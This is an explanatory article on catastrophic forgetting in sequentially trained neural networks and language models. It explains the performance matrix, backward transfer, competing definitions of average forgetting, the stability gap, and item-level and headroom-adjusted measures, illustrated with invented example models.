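# Catastrophic forgetting in sequentially trained models: measuring it task by task, and why it falls on some data more than others

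## What catastrophic forgetting is and how it is studied

Catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference, is the rapid and severe loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on something new. For example, a network that has learned to recognise one set of images will often fail on that set after training briefly on only a second set. Researchers usually study this with sequential training, in which they divide the training data into tasks, each with its own test set, and train the network on one task after another with little or no access to data from earlier tasks. They measure forgetting as the drop in an old task's test score after the network trains on later tasks.

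### How a step for new data changes old answers

A neural network is a calculation whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. An input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, passes through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds the products and passes on the result. Most weights affect the outputs for many different inputs, and none holds a particular fact. This parameter sharing allows a network to handle images it has never seen.

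Training changes the weights by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the network's answers are on a batch of examples. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, gives for each weight the direction in which a small change would make the loss rise, and how steeply. A gradient step moves all the weights, θ, a little the other way:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The loss covers only the current batch, so nothing in the formula prevents the step from changing the model's answers on other data.

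Interference is a change in a network's outputs on old data caused by updates for new data, and it can occur with only two weights. Suppose a network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 1) with the weights (0.5, 0.5). A new task requires the output 0 for the input (1, 0), where the network currently gives 0.5. Gradient steps on the new example push w₁ down to 0 and leave w₂ unchanged because x₂ is zero. Training ends with the weights (0, 0.5), which give the correct output for the new input but reduce the output for the old one from 1 to 0.5. The weights (0, 1) fit both examples, and training on the two in alternation would have found them.

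The same holds for networks of useful size. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) points out that a network that forgets its first task under sequential training can learn both tasks from interleaved examples, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

### The first demonstrations

Researchers knew from the start that new training would disturb a model's old answers, but they expected the damage to be mild. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the effects of a new task's many small weight changes on older tasks would mostly cancel out. Van de Ven and colleagues describe this guess alongside the results that soon overturned it.

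Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published the best known of those results in 1989. Their network first learned the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, until it got every sum right, and then trained on the 17 that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the ones fell to 20% within one to five trials on the twos, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth trial. Accuracy fell in the first trials even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets.

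The word "catastrophic" distinguishes this kind of forgetting from the more gradual forgetting seen in people. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as *dax* with *regal*) and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the old pairs faded gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a similar task, it lost the old pairs abruptly.

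Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in networks that studied items in sequence. He also found that the networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones fell, or at least failed to improve steadily, as learning went on.

The suspected cause of forgetting was the single set of shared weights, which also lets networks generalise, so the problem is hard to remove. A learning system needs both plasticity, the capacity to learn new material, and stability, the capacity to keep what it has learned. Freezing every weight gives perfect stability but prevents learning. Several early remedies made the network use fewer units for each input so that old and new material overlapped less. This reduced interference, but French notes that the networks then generalised less well.

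His review also contains two early clues about which material is at risk. New data is most likely to cause catastrophic forgetting when its inputs are very similar to the old ones but its correct outputs are quite different. And in domains with a lot of regular structure, McRae and Hetherington found in 1993 that interference disappeared if the network had first trained on a random sample from the domain. Their networks were tiny, and much larger pre-trained models do forget, but the idea that broad prior training offers some protection has lasted.

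### Three set-ups

Two experiments can use the same tasks in the same order and still not be comparable, because the network may have to work out different things at test time. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) sorts experiments into three set-ups on this basis. Its simplest example is Split MNIST, which divides a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits into five tasks: 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9.

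In task-incremental learning, the network receives the task's identity along with the image. For a handwritten 1 from the first task, it only has to choose between 0 and 1. In domain-incremental learning, the question stays the same while the inputs change, and the network does not receive the task's identity. It learns to classify 0 and 1 as even or odd, then 2 and 3, and so on, and must finally do this for any digit. In class-incremental learning, the list of possible answers grows, and after all five tasks the network has to identify the digit from all ten candidates.

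Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, ran Split MNIST all three ways, 20 times each, pairing the digits at random in every run. They compared plain sequential training with joint training, in which the network is trained on the data from all tasks together. The scores are average accuracies over the five tasks at the end of training.

| Set-up | Question at test time | Sequential training | Joint training |
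|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | The pair is known; which of its two digits is this? | 84.3% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | Is this the first or the second digit of its pair? | 60.1% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is this? | 19.9% | 98.2% |

These averages are hard to compare directly because the networks don't all choose among the same number of answers. With two possible answers, a network that has completely forgotten a task still scores about 50% on it by chance. With ten, it can score zero by predicting only recent digits. Suppose the network gets 99% on the last pair it learned. An average of 60.1% then means about 50% on the other four pairs, and an average of 19.9% means almost zero. Relative to guessing, the domain-incremental network has lost about as much as the class-incremental one, even though its score is three times as high. Only the task-incremental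 network clearly retained something, scoring roughly 80% on the older pairs. This comparison assumes that each network does about equally well on all four older pairs. An average of 50% could also come from two pairs that the network still classifies correctly and two whose labels it now swaps.

Guessing explains only part of the difference. On Split CIFAR-100, a harder sequence of ten tasks, each with ten kinds of colour image, sequential training fell short of joint training by 17 percentage points in the task-incremental set-up, 28 in the domain-incremental and 42 in the class-incremental.

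One reason lies in the output layer. A class-incremental network has an output unit for every digit, and each training image raises the score of its own digit and lowers the scores of the others. While the network trains on 8 and 9, every image lowers the scores for 0 to 7 and none raises them. In the task-incremental set-up, the calculation leaves out the units for older digits, so only changes in the shared layers below can harm performance on those digits.

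The other reason is that the network must compare classes it has never seen together. Learning to tell 0 from 1 and 2 from 3 does not teach it to tell 1 from 2. An experiment with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, supports this. The method scored 99.1% in the task-incremental set-up but only 20.6% in the class-incremental one, hardly better than taking no measures against forgetting. When van de Ven and colleagues instead stored 100 images of each digit and mixed them into later training, so that the network saw old and new digits together, the class-incremental score rose to 88.8%. A large drop in this set-up is therefore partly a failure to learn comparisons the network never had a chance to make, and only partly a loss of something it once knew.

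### The stages of a language model as a task sequence

Modern language models are normally trained in sequential stages. Pre-training starts from random weights and trains the network on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This produces a base model, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical applications. Fine-tuning is any further training of such a model on narrower material. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses that are paired with instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader or an automatic check scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists human preferences, mathematical reasoning and tool use among the targets of reinforcement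 learning.

Fine-tuning does not have to change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes the pre-trained weights and trains an adapter, a pair of small matrices B and A, for each chosen weight matrix W. The layer then computes with W + BA. B and A are thin, so they add few trainable weights. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method can cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000. Removing the adapter restores the original model. While the adapter is in place, however, BA can change the answer to any input, so a model with frozen weights can still forget.

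Each stage starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, that the previous stage produced. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes this kind of development, with four stages of "mid-training" on curated text between pre-training and the final specialisation. The post-training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) has eight stages in a fixed order: supervised fine-tuning; reinforcement learning for reasoning, for coding and for following instructions; three stages of training as a tool-using agent; and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each stage can damage what the model learned in earlier ones. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Continual Learning in Transition* that researchers should measure forgetting over the whole post-training pipeline rather than over any single fine-tuning step.

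The same test for forgetting applies to language models with little change. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) counts a language model as having forgotten catastrophically if its loss on data outside the fine-tuning task is much higher after fine-tuning than before. The tasks are less cleanly separated than pairs of digits. In *Rufus-Air*, for example, code appears in the supervised fine-tuning data and again in two later stages, so later stages train some abilities repeatedly and others not at all. If an ability declines after a late stage, the cause may be what that stage taught, or only how long ago the model last saw anything similar.

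### Other meanings of forgetting

The word "forgetting" has two other technical uses. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) uses "forgetting event" for when a network misclassifies a training example that it classified correctly earlier in the same run. This happens without a new task, because batches from the same dataset interfere with one another.

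Machine unlearning deliberately removes the influence of chosen material, such as personal data or copyrighted text, while aiming to keep the model's other abilities (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*). The strictest version requires a model statistically indistinguishable from one that never trained on the material. Someone who unlearns material must show that the information is gone, and a refusal to answer proves little. For an ordinary user, however, a model that no longer answers is already a problem. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) distinguishes harmful from beneficial forgetting in general. From here on, "forgetting" alone means the harmful loss of an old task after training on a new one.

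### Where the loss falls

Forgetting can be nearly total or nearly absent in the same kind of network. Bell and Lawrence (2021), in *Behavioral experiments for understanding catastrophic forgetting*, trained small two-layer networks to sort images of stripes into two categories by how closely the stripes were spaced. For some networks, the second task moved the boundary between the categories, so the same spacing could now require a different answer. For others, the boundary stayed the same and only the tilt of the stripes changed. Both groups learned both tasks. In the group with the moved boundary, loss on the first task rose from 0.087 to 1.412, about twice the loss from giving both categories even odds on every image. In the group with the tilted stripes, it rose from 0.076 to 0.079.

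Bell and Lawrence then fixed the first task and drew 30 second tasks at random, all equally far from the first in spacing and tilt combined. Only some of them caused forgetting. The networks were tiny and the images artificial, so we can learn little about language models from the numbers, but the experiment shows that whether a network forgets a task also depends on what it learns afterwards and how the new answers bear on the old ones. A model that has learned hundreds of things and then trains on one more will not forget them all equally, so the next question is which ones it forgets most and why.

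## The performance matrix and the scores computed from it

To see which tasks a model has forgotten, researchers need its score on each task at several points in training. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) proposed arranging these scores in a table, the performance matrix. Most earlier work on task sequences had reported only average performance across all tasks.

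### Building the matrix

Suppose there are T tasks. Researchers train the model on task 1 and then test it on all T tasks. The scores form the first row of the matrix. They then train the model on task 2 and test it on all T tasks again to get the second row, and continue until the matrix has T rows and T columns. The entry a(i,j) is the score on task j after the model finishes training on task i.

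The matrix below is for an invented model, X, that learns four tasks in order. The scores are percentages of correct answers. Every question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25.

| Training finished on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90 | 30 | 25 | 28 |
| Task 2 | 87 | 85 | 25 | 31 |
| Task 3 | 84 | 80 | 80 | 35 |
| Task 4 | 80 | 75 | 70 | 88 |

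The diagonal (90, 85, 80, 88) shows X's score on each task just after learning it. The last row shows its scores on all the tasks after the final one. Each column tracks the score on one task as training continues. The score on task 1 fell three points during task 2, three more during task 3 and another four during task 4. The entries above the diagonal are scores on tasks that X had not yet trained on. Most are close to chance, but the 35 for task 4 suggests that training on the first three tasks helped X with the fourth.

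One network can have two different matrices, depending on which answers it may choose from at test time. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) calls the task-incremental version of the test "multi-head" and the class-incremental version "single-head". If a task has only one class, multi-head testing leaves the network only the correct answer to choose.

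### Average accuracy and transfer

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato computed three scores from the matrix. Average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

average accuracy = Σ (j = 1 to T) a(T,j) / T

Backward transfer compares the last row with the diagonal. It leaves out the last task, which no later training could have affected:

backward transfer = Σ (j = 1 to T−1) [a(T,j) − a(j,j)] / (T−1)

A negative value means loss. Forward transfer uses the entries just above the diagonal to measure how far earlier training helped with a task before the model trained on it:

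forward transfer = Σ (j = 2 to T) [a(j−1,j) − b(j)] / (T−1)

Here b(j) is the score a network with random weights gets on task j. If b(j) is 25 for every task, X has a forward transfer of (5 + 0 + 10)/3 = 5. Its average accuracy is 78.25 and its backward transfer is −10.

Now take a second model, Y, with the same scores as X just after learning each task but a different last row.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average accuracy | Backward transfer |
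|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y, just after learning | 90 | 85 | 80 | 88 | | |
| X at the end | 80 | 75 | 70 | 88 | 78.25 | −10 |
| Y at the end | 60 | 85 | 80 | 88 | 78.25 | −10 |

Model X lost ten points on each of three tasks. Model Y lost thirty on task 1 and nothing on the other two. Y is therefore much worse than X for anyone who needs task 1, but better for tasks 2 and 3.

The averages match because average accuracy equals the mean of the diagonal plus (T−1)/T times backward transfer, which here is 85.75 − 7.5. Two models with the same diagonal and the same average accuracy therefore have the same backward transfer, so reporting both scores adds no information about where the loss fell. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato advise choosing, between models of similar average accuracy, the one with the larger backward and forward transfer. That advice can't separate X from Y if their forward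 transfer is also equal. To tell them apart, we need the loss on each task or an index of concentration computed from those losses. Item-level counts show how concentrated the loss is within a task.

### Average forgetting

Chaudhry and colleagues measure the loss on a task from the best score the model had on it at any earlier stage:

average forgetting = Σ (j = 1 to T−1) [max (i < T) a(i,j) − a(T,j)] / (T−1)

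A positive value means loss. If no score on a task ever rose above its diagonal value, average forgetting is backward transfer with the sign reversed, so it is 10 for both X and Y.

The two scores differ when accuracy on a task rises after the model has learned it and then falls. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, accuracy on the first of four tasks is 0.7 just after learning, then 0.8, 0.6 and finally 0.5. Forgetting is 0.3 when measured from the peak and 0.2 when measured from the diagonal. The same task can even count as a gain in one score and a loss in the other. A task that scores 85 just after learning, 93 one stage later and 89 at the end contributes a gain of four points to backward transfer and a loss of four points to average forgetting.

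A task's best earlier score can't be lower than its diagonal score, so average forgetting is never smaller than the loss implied by backward transfer. The difference between them is the best earlier score minus the diagonal score, averaged over the tasks, whether or not the model later lost that improvement. The best earlier score can also come from a stage before the model trained on the task, which matters for pre-trained language models because they may already do well on a task before they train on it in the sequence.

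When backward transfer and forgetting differ only in sign, the second score adds no evidence. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compares ordinary sequential fine-tuning of the language model Qwen3 with a method that selects training examples by their gradients. Backward transfer was −18.5 points for ordinary fine-tuning and −4.3 for the method, and forgetting was 18.5 and 4.3. The paper treats the forgetting scores as confirming the backward transfer scores, but they are the same measurement. The breakdown by task is more informative. Under ordinary fine-tuning, losses totaled 37.1 points, and 32.5 of those came from a single drop in the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, during training on medical exam questions.

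### One name, several formulas

Other works use the name "average forgetting" for different calculations. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) measures the loss from the score just after learning, not from the peak. *Neuromorphic Continual Learning for Sequential Deployment of Nuclear Plant Monitoring Systems* (2026) does the same but counts every gain as zero, so an improvement on one task can't cancel a loss on another. BeGin's software documentation, *Metrics for CL*, reverses the sign, so a negative value means loss, and divides by T instead of T−1.

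A third invented model, Z, has the same diagonal as X and Y. Its score on task 1 rises to 96 after task 2 and ends at 78. Its score on task 2 stays at 85 until the last stage, then rises to 94, and its score on task 3 ends at 71. The four formulas give four different results for Z.

| Definition used by | Earlier score | Treatment of gains | Divisor | Z's "average forgetting" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
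| Chaudhry and colleagues | Best so far | Offset losses | T−1 | 6 |
| De Lange and colleagues | Just after learning | Offset losses | T−1 | 4 |
| *Neuromorphic Continual Learning* | Just after learning | Count as zero | T−1 | 7 |
| BeGin | Just after learning | Offset losses | T | −3 |

Forgetting figures from different papers are therefore not comparable until the reader has checked the formula behind each. Each figure is also an average, and the loss on a single task can be larger. In the nuclear plant study, average forgetting was 0.139, but the first task's score fell by 0.179, from 1.000 to 0.821, after two more tasks.

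Average forgetting may also be low because the model learned little to begin with. A model that reaches only 70, 65, 60 and 68 on the four tasks and keeps those scores has zero average forgetting, but its average accuracy is 12.5 points below that of X and Y. To catch such cases, Chaudhry and colleagues introduced a companion score, intransigence, which measures a model's inability to learn a new task. They train a reference model on the data of all tasks up to task k and subtract the sequential model's diagonal score a(k,k) from the reference model's score on task k. Methods that hold the weights close to their old values tend to reduce forgetting but increase intransigence.

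*Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) raises a different objection, that a difference in accuracy counts ordinary confusion between similar classes as forgetting. A network that has learned to recognise wolves and later learns huskies may label some wolves as huskies. Its accuracy on wolves then falls, although it may recognise the features of a wolf as well as before. The same ambiguity makes large drops in the class-incremental set-up hard to interpret.

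### Temporary drops between the rows

The matrix has one row per task, so it does not show how performance changed while the model was learning a task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato noted that more frequent testing would add rows and turn each column into a learning curve. De Lange and colleagues tested their networks after every update.

De Lange and colleagues first tested experience replay, which mixes stored old examples into later training. In one experiment, a network learned to recognize 100 kinds of image over 20 tasks. Accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply when a new task began and then partly recovered, a pattern they named the stability gap. At the end of training, average accuracy over all the tasks was 32.9%. They also recorded the lowest accuracy on each earlier task since the network had learned it, and these minimums averaged 0.5%. When they tested only once every 1,000 updates, that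 average was 3.6%, because the tests missed some of the lowest points.

De Lange and colleagues explain the drop by splitting the gradient into a part that improves the new task and a part that protects the old ones. When a new task begins, the network has just finished fitting the old data, so the replayed examples produce almost no gradient and the first updates are driven almost entirely by the new task. As these updates worsen performance on the old tasks, the loss on the replayed examples rises, their gradient grows, and the network learns them again. Penalties on weight changes, such as elastic weight consolidation, have a similar weakness because the penalty is zero until the weights move. De Lange and colleagues found the same drop with those methods.

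The gap grows as tasks become less alike. In another of their experiments, three tasks used the same handwritten digits at different rotations. Increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered the final average accuracy by 6.6 points but the average minimum by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%. The final scores alone would greatly understate the effect of the rotation.

A larger replay sample would not remove the problem. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports severe drops even when the network trains on all the old data together with the new. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy, 2025) describes the same result for momentum and Adam, two widely used training algorithms. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) reports, in its review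 of earlier work, that other groups have found the gap in continued pre-training of language models and even between tasks drawn from the same distribution.

*The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) extended the finding to agents that learn by trial and error. The agents balanced a simulated pole, and each new task kept the physics and rewards but applied a different geometric transformation to the agents' observations. Although the agents kept practising all earlier tasks, with each of four learning algorithms their performance on old tasks fell sharply after at least one change of task, then recovered partly or fully.

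Pusch and colleagues also tested networks whose weights lay on a straight line between those before and after training on a new task. For two of the algorithms, performance on the first task stayed high all along this line, although it had dropped steeply during training. A path without forgetting therefore existed, but gradient descent followed a different path. For the other two algorithms, performance also fell along the line.

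The Rijksuniversiteit Groningen news item *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* (November 2026) describes an article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* about whether people also have a stability gap. It distinguishes the permanent loss that follows when a network stops practising an old task from the temporary loss that occurs even when practice continues.

The matrix can't distinguish a temporary loss from a lasting one, because each entry depends on when the stage ended. Scores on old tasks may dip and then recover by the end of a long stage, but a short stage could end near the bottom of the dip.

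### When accuracy has already reached zero

Accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong, so it can fall no further once every answer on a task is wrong. Most classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns the network's outputs into a probability for each class, and these probabilities carry more detail than accuracy does. In *The Gentle Collapse*, Anwar, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe two models that both misclassify an image of class 0. Model A assigns the four classes probabilities of 0.48, 0.49, 0.02 and 0.01, and model B assigns 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.15. Both answers count as wrong, although A gives the correct class almost as much probability as its top choice and B gives it the least of the four.

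Anwar and colleagues propose six measures based on these probabilities. Each ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better. In the formulas below, p is the probability of the true class, m is the highest probability given to any class, r is the true class's rank and C is the number of classes. A task's score is the average over its test images. The last two columns apply the formulas to the example.

| Measure | Formula for one image | Model A | Model B |
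|---|---|---|---|
| True-label confidence | p | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Confusion margin | 1 + p − m | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| True-label rank | 1 − (r − 1)/(C − 1) | 0.67 | 0 |
| Logarithmic rank | 1 − ln r / ln C | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reciprocal rank | (C − r)/((C − 1)r) | 0.33 | 0 |
| Normalised KL divergence | 1 − min(−ln p, ln C)/ln C | 0.47 | 0 |

To test the measures, Anwar and colleagues trained an image network on 100 classes in five tasks, with replay, and scored every class after each pass through the training data. Accuracy on a class was exactly zero in 31 of these observations. The middle half of their confusion margins ran from 0.32 to 0.50, with values as high as 0.85, so the classes had not all been forgotten to the same degree. Their median true-label rank was 0.65, only modestly better than the 0.5 that a random ordering of the classes would average.

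Some of the new measures also cluster near zero. The middle half of the values ran only from 0.00 to 0.01 for true-label confidence and from 0.02 to 0.04 for normalised KL divergence. The confusion margin and the three rank measures reach their maximum of 1 whenever the model ranks the true class first, whether its probability is 0.3 or 0.99. They therefore miss any weakening that has not yet produced a wrong answer, which the two confidence-based measures can detect.

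The extra detail also helped when Anwar and colleagues replayed more examples from the classes whose scores were falling fastest. When they estimated the trend from only three passes through the data, final accuracy was 34.8% using accuracy as the signal and 41.1% using either logarithmic rank or the ordinary training loss, which is also continuous. The advantage therefore seems to come from using a continuous signal, and researchers can get much of it from the training loss they already record.

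### Measures that do not start from the final score

Backward transfer and average forgetting both measure retention, or how well a model still performs on an old task after learning new ones. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, compared retention with three other measures:

- Relearning is how much faster the network masters a task the second time than the first.
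- Activation overlap is how far two inputs activate the same internal units. An old theory blames this overlap for forgetting.
- Pairwise interference is the change in error on one example after a single update on another. With J as the error, the interference from example b on example a is J(θ_new; a) − J(θ_old; a), where the update from θ_old to θ_new used only b.

They used these measures to rank four optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes the simple step described earlier. Momentum adds part of the previous steps, RMSProp scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, and Adam combines the two. The networks alternated between two pairs of image classes, training on each pair twice, and switched pairs once their running accuracy had stayed at 90% for five steps.

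On handwritten digits, the best optimizer depended on the measure. RMSProp had by far the best retention, but SGD was clearly the best at relearning. SGD also did best on pairwise interference, with RMSProp second and momentum and Adam far behind. Despite its strong retention, RMSProp had the second-highest activation overlap, after Adam, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that overlap alone causes forgetting.

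On pictures of clothing, retention was below 0.001 for all four optimisers. A performance matrix would have shown complete forgetting for all four, but the networks still differed in how quickly they relearned the task, and SGD again came first.

The rankings also changed with the problem. Ashley and colleagues trained networks to predict future rewards in two simulated control problems. In one, Mountain Car, SGD had the worst pairwise interference of the four optimizers and Adam was among the better two, the only time Adam did so well on any measure. Because Adam often did badly elsewhere, Ashley and colleagues advise against it where forgetting is a risk. Their networks were shallow and their problems small, so that advice may not carry over to large language models. Their other recommendation, which depends less on scale, is that studies of forgetting between tasks should report relearning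 alongside retention, because the system that does best on one may not do best on the other.

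## How to tell concentrated forgetting from spread forgetting

Forgetting is concentrated when most of the loss falls on a few tasks, categories or examples, and spread when the loss is about even across them. By this definition, model Y's forgetting was concentrated and model X's was spread. Real results are harder to classify. A task may show the largest loss only because the model had learned it best, because it came first in the sequence or because its test set is small. And when a task shows no loss, the model may still have lost many correct answers and gained as many new ones.

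### Losses that an average hides

A test score treats all questions as interchangeable. If a model forgets one US president and learns another, its score on a history test stays the same. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, object that knowing one fact does not make up for losing another, and they compare the answers to each test item before and after a stage of training. Item-level forgetting is the share of items that the model answered correctly before the stage and wrongly after it. Its opposite, item-level gain, is the share that went from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is the difference between the two:

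accuracy after − accuracy before = item-level gain − item-level forgetting

A model can lose and gain many correct answers on a task while its overall score barely changes. When the 7-billion-weight version of the language model Qwen2.5 trained further on code, it went from right to wrong on 9.5% of Harmon and colleagues' logic questions and from wrong to right on 9.7%, corrected for guessing. A performance matrix would show almost no change because the losses and gains nearly cancel.

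Such flips can also happen when a model learns nothing new. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, studied language models that had been compressed, for example by storing their weights less precisely. The compressed models were about as accurate as the originals because similar numbers of answers had flipped from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

Item-level forgetting is a share of all items, so a model that knew little beforehand can't score high on it. *ForgetBench* (2026), which follows facts edited into a language model over many rounds, uses a conditional version that measures how many of the items that are right in one round are still right in the next. A model that had 80 of 100 items right and lost ten has lost 10% of the items but 12.5% of its right answers.

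### Lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, some right answers are guesses, and a lucky guess that later turns into an unlucky one looks like forgetting. Harmon and colleagues estimate how often this happens from accuracy alone. They assume that the model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. Every wrong answer is then a failed guess. Since a guess fails k − 1 times for each time it succeeds, the share of lucky answers before training is

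(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1)

For a lucky answer to count as forgotten, the model must also get the item wrong after training. Harmon and colleagues take the probability of this to be the overall error rate after training, which gives

expected chance flips = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

They subtract this from the raw item-level forgetting and set any negative result to zero.

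Suppose accuracy on a test with four options falls from 80% to 70%, and raw forgetting is 10 points. The share of lucky answers before training is 0.20/3, or 6.7%. Multiplying this by the later error rate of 0.30 gives 2 points of chance flips, which leaves 8 points of adjusted forgetting. Harmon and colleagues use the same example and report about 6 points, but that does not follow from their formula.

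The example is also a little unrealistic. A ten-point drop with ten points of raw forgetting means no item went from wrong to right, but the formula for lucky losses also applies to lucky gains and predicts 2 points of them. A more likely result is 12 points lost and 2 gained.

The weaker of the correction's two assumptions is that guesses before and after training are independent. A model often still can't answer the questions it couldn't answer before training. If the model in the example still knows none of the answers it guessed, and guesses again at random, three quarters of its lucky answers become wrong. These chance flips account for 5 points, leaving only 5 points of adjusted forgetting. If it repeats its old guesses instead, there are no chance flips and adjusted forgetting is the full 10 points.

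The formula can show forgetting even in a model that has not changed. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest, for an accuracy of 70%. If we test it twice and it guesses afresh each time, 7.5% of the items will go from right to wrong. The formula predicts only 3%, so the model would appear to have forgotten 4.5% of the test. With fresh guesses, the formula is exact for a model that knows nothing but subtracts too little for guessing when a model knows a lot.

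The other assumption, uniform guessing, fails when a model can rule out some of the options. If it always narrows four options to two and guesses between them, an error rate of 20% implies that another 20% of its answers were lucky guesses, three times the formula's estimate. The assumption also fails when the model knows the answer but doesn't give it in the required format, because the answer is marked wrong even though the model didn't guess.

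Even a perfect version of this correction would only adjust the total. It can't identify which of the lost items were lucky guesses, so to find out which examples a model forgets, the model has to answer each item several times.

### How much there was to lose

A model can't forget what it never learned, so a comparison between tasks has to allow for headroom, the amount each task could have lost. There are at least three ways to express a loss, and the choice can change which task appears to have lost the most. The three tasks below are invented, with scores in percent and a chance level of 25.

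| Task | Before learning it | Just after | At the end | Points lost | Share of above-chance score lost | Share of learning gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 90 | 80 | 10 | 15% | 33% |
| Q | 25 | 45 | 37 | 8 | 40% | 40% |
| R | 80 | 85 | 80 | 5 | 8% | 100% |

P lost the most points, and Q lost the largest share of its score above chance. R lost all the improvement gained from training on it, but it still has one of the two highest scores.

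Which of the three measures is best depends on the purpose. Points suit someone who uses the model, because that person cares about the final scores. The share of the above-chance score better measures how much of an ability survives. The share of the learning gain isolates what the model learned at that stage, but it becomes unstable when the gain is small. If the score of 85 on task R were really 83, the gain would be 3 points instead of 5, and an error of a point or two in the final score would change the result by tens of percentage points.

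Published measures of relative forgetting divide the drop in accuracy by different baselines. *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar, 2026) and *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) use the accuracy just after learning. *Improving Plasticity in Online Continual Learning via Collaborative Learning* (Wang, Michel and colleagues, 2023) uses the best earlier score. It includes an example of two learners, one of which always scores half as much as the other. Average forgetting is 12.5 points for the stronger learner and 6.25 for the weaker, but both lose 42% by the relative measure.

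These ratios do not subtract the chance level. If accuracy on a two-option test falls from 80% to 50%, the ratio gives a loss of 37.5%, even though the model now does no better than chance. In the class-incremental set-up, the chance level also falls with each new task, and *New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (2023) proposes rescaling scores by the number of classes seen so far.

Harmon and colleagues report each loss with a ceiling, which is their estimate of the share of items the model could answer without guessing before the further training. After instruction tuning, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model showed adjusted forgetting of 8.7% on both language and liberal arts questions. The ceilings were 31.0% for language and 65.3% for liberal arts, so the model lost 28% of what it could have lost in language and 13% in liberal arts.

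In *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) proposed dividing the accuracy lost on a task by the accuracy gained in learning it. This reversed a conclusion in their experiments, which compared a network's own answers with those of a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activations. The probe's accuracy fell by far fewer points than the network's, but it had also risen less during learning, because earlier tasks had already taught the network useful features. Both lost nearly all of their gain, except on the first few tasks.

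A researcher can also control for the gain statistically. In *When the Same Musical Knowledge Forgets Differently*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models forget facts about music more easily when they learn them from text or from recordings. If the models had learned more from one source, they would have had more to lose there. Liu and colleagues therefore recorded the gain on every item and included it in the analysis, so that they compared items with similar gains.

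### Place in the sequence

In most experiments the first task goes through more later training than any other. The losses of model X look perfectly even at the end of the sequence, but they built up at different speeds:

| Points lost by X | One stage later | Two stages later | Three stages later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Task 2 | 5 | 10 | |
| Task 3 | 10 | | |

X lost three points on task 1 and ten on task 3, each measured one stage after X learned it. Task 3 may be more fragile, or task 4, which followed it, may do more damage than the other tasks. We can't tell which from a single task order, because each task appears in only one position and with only one successor.

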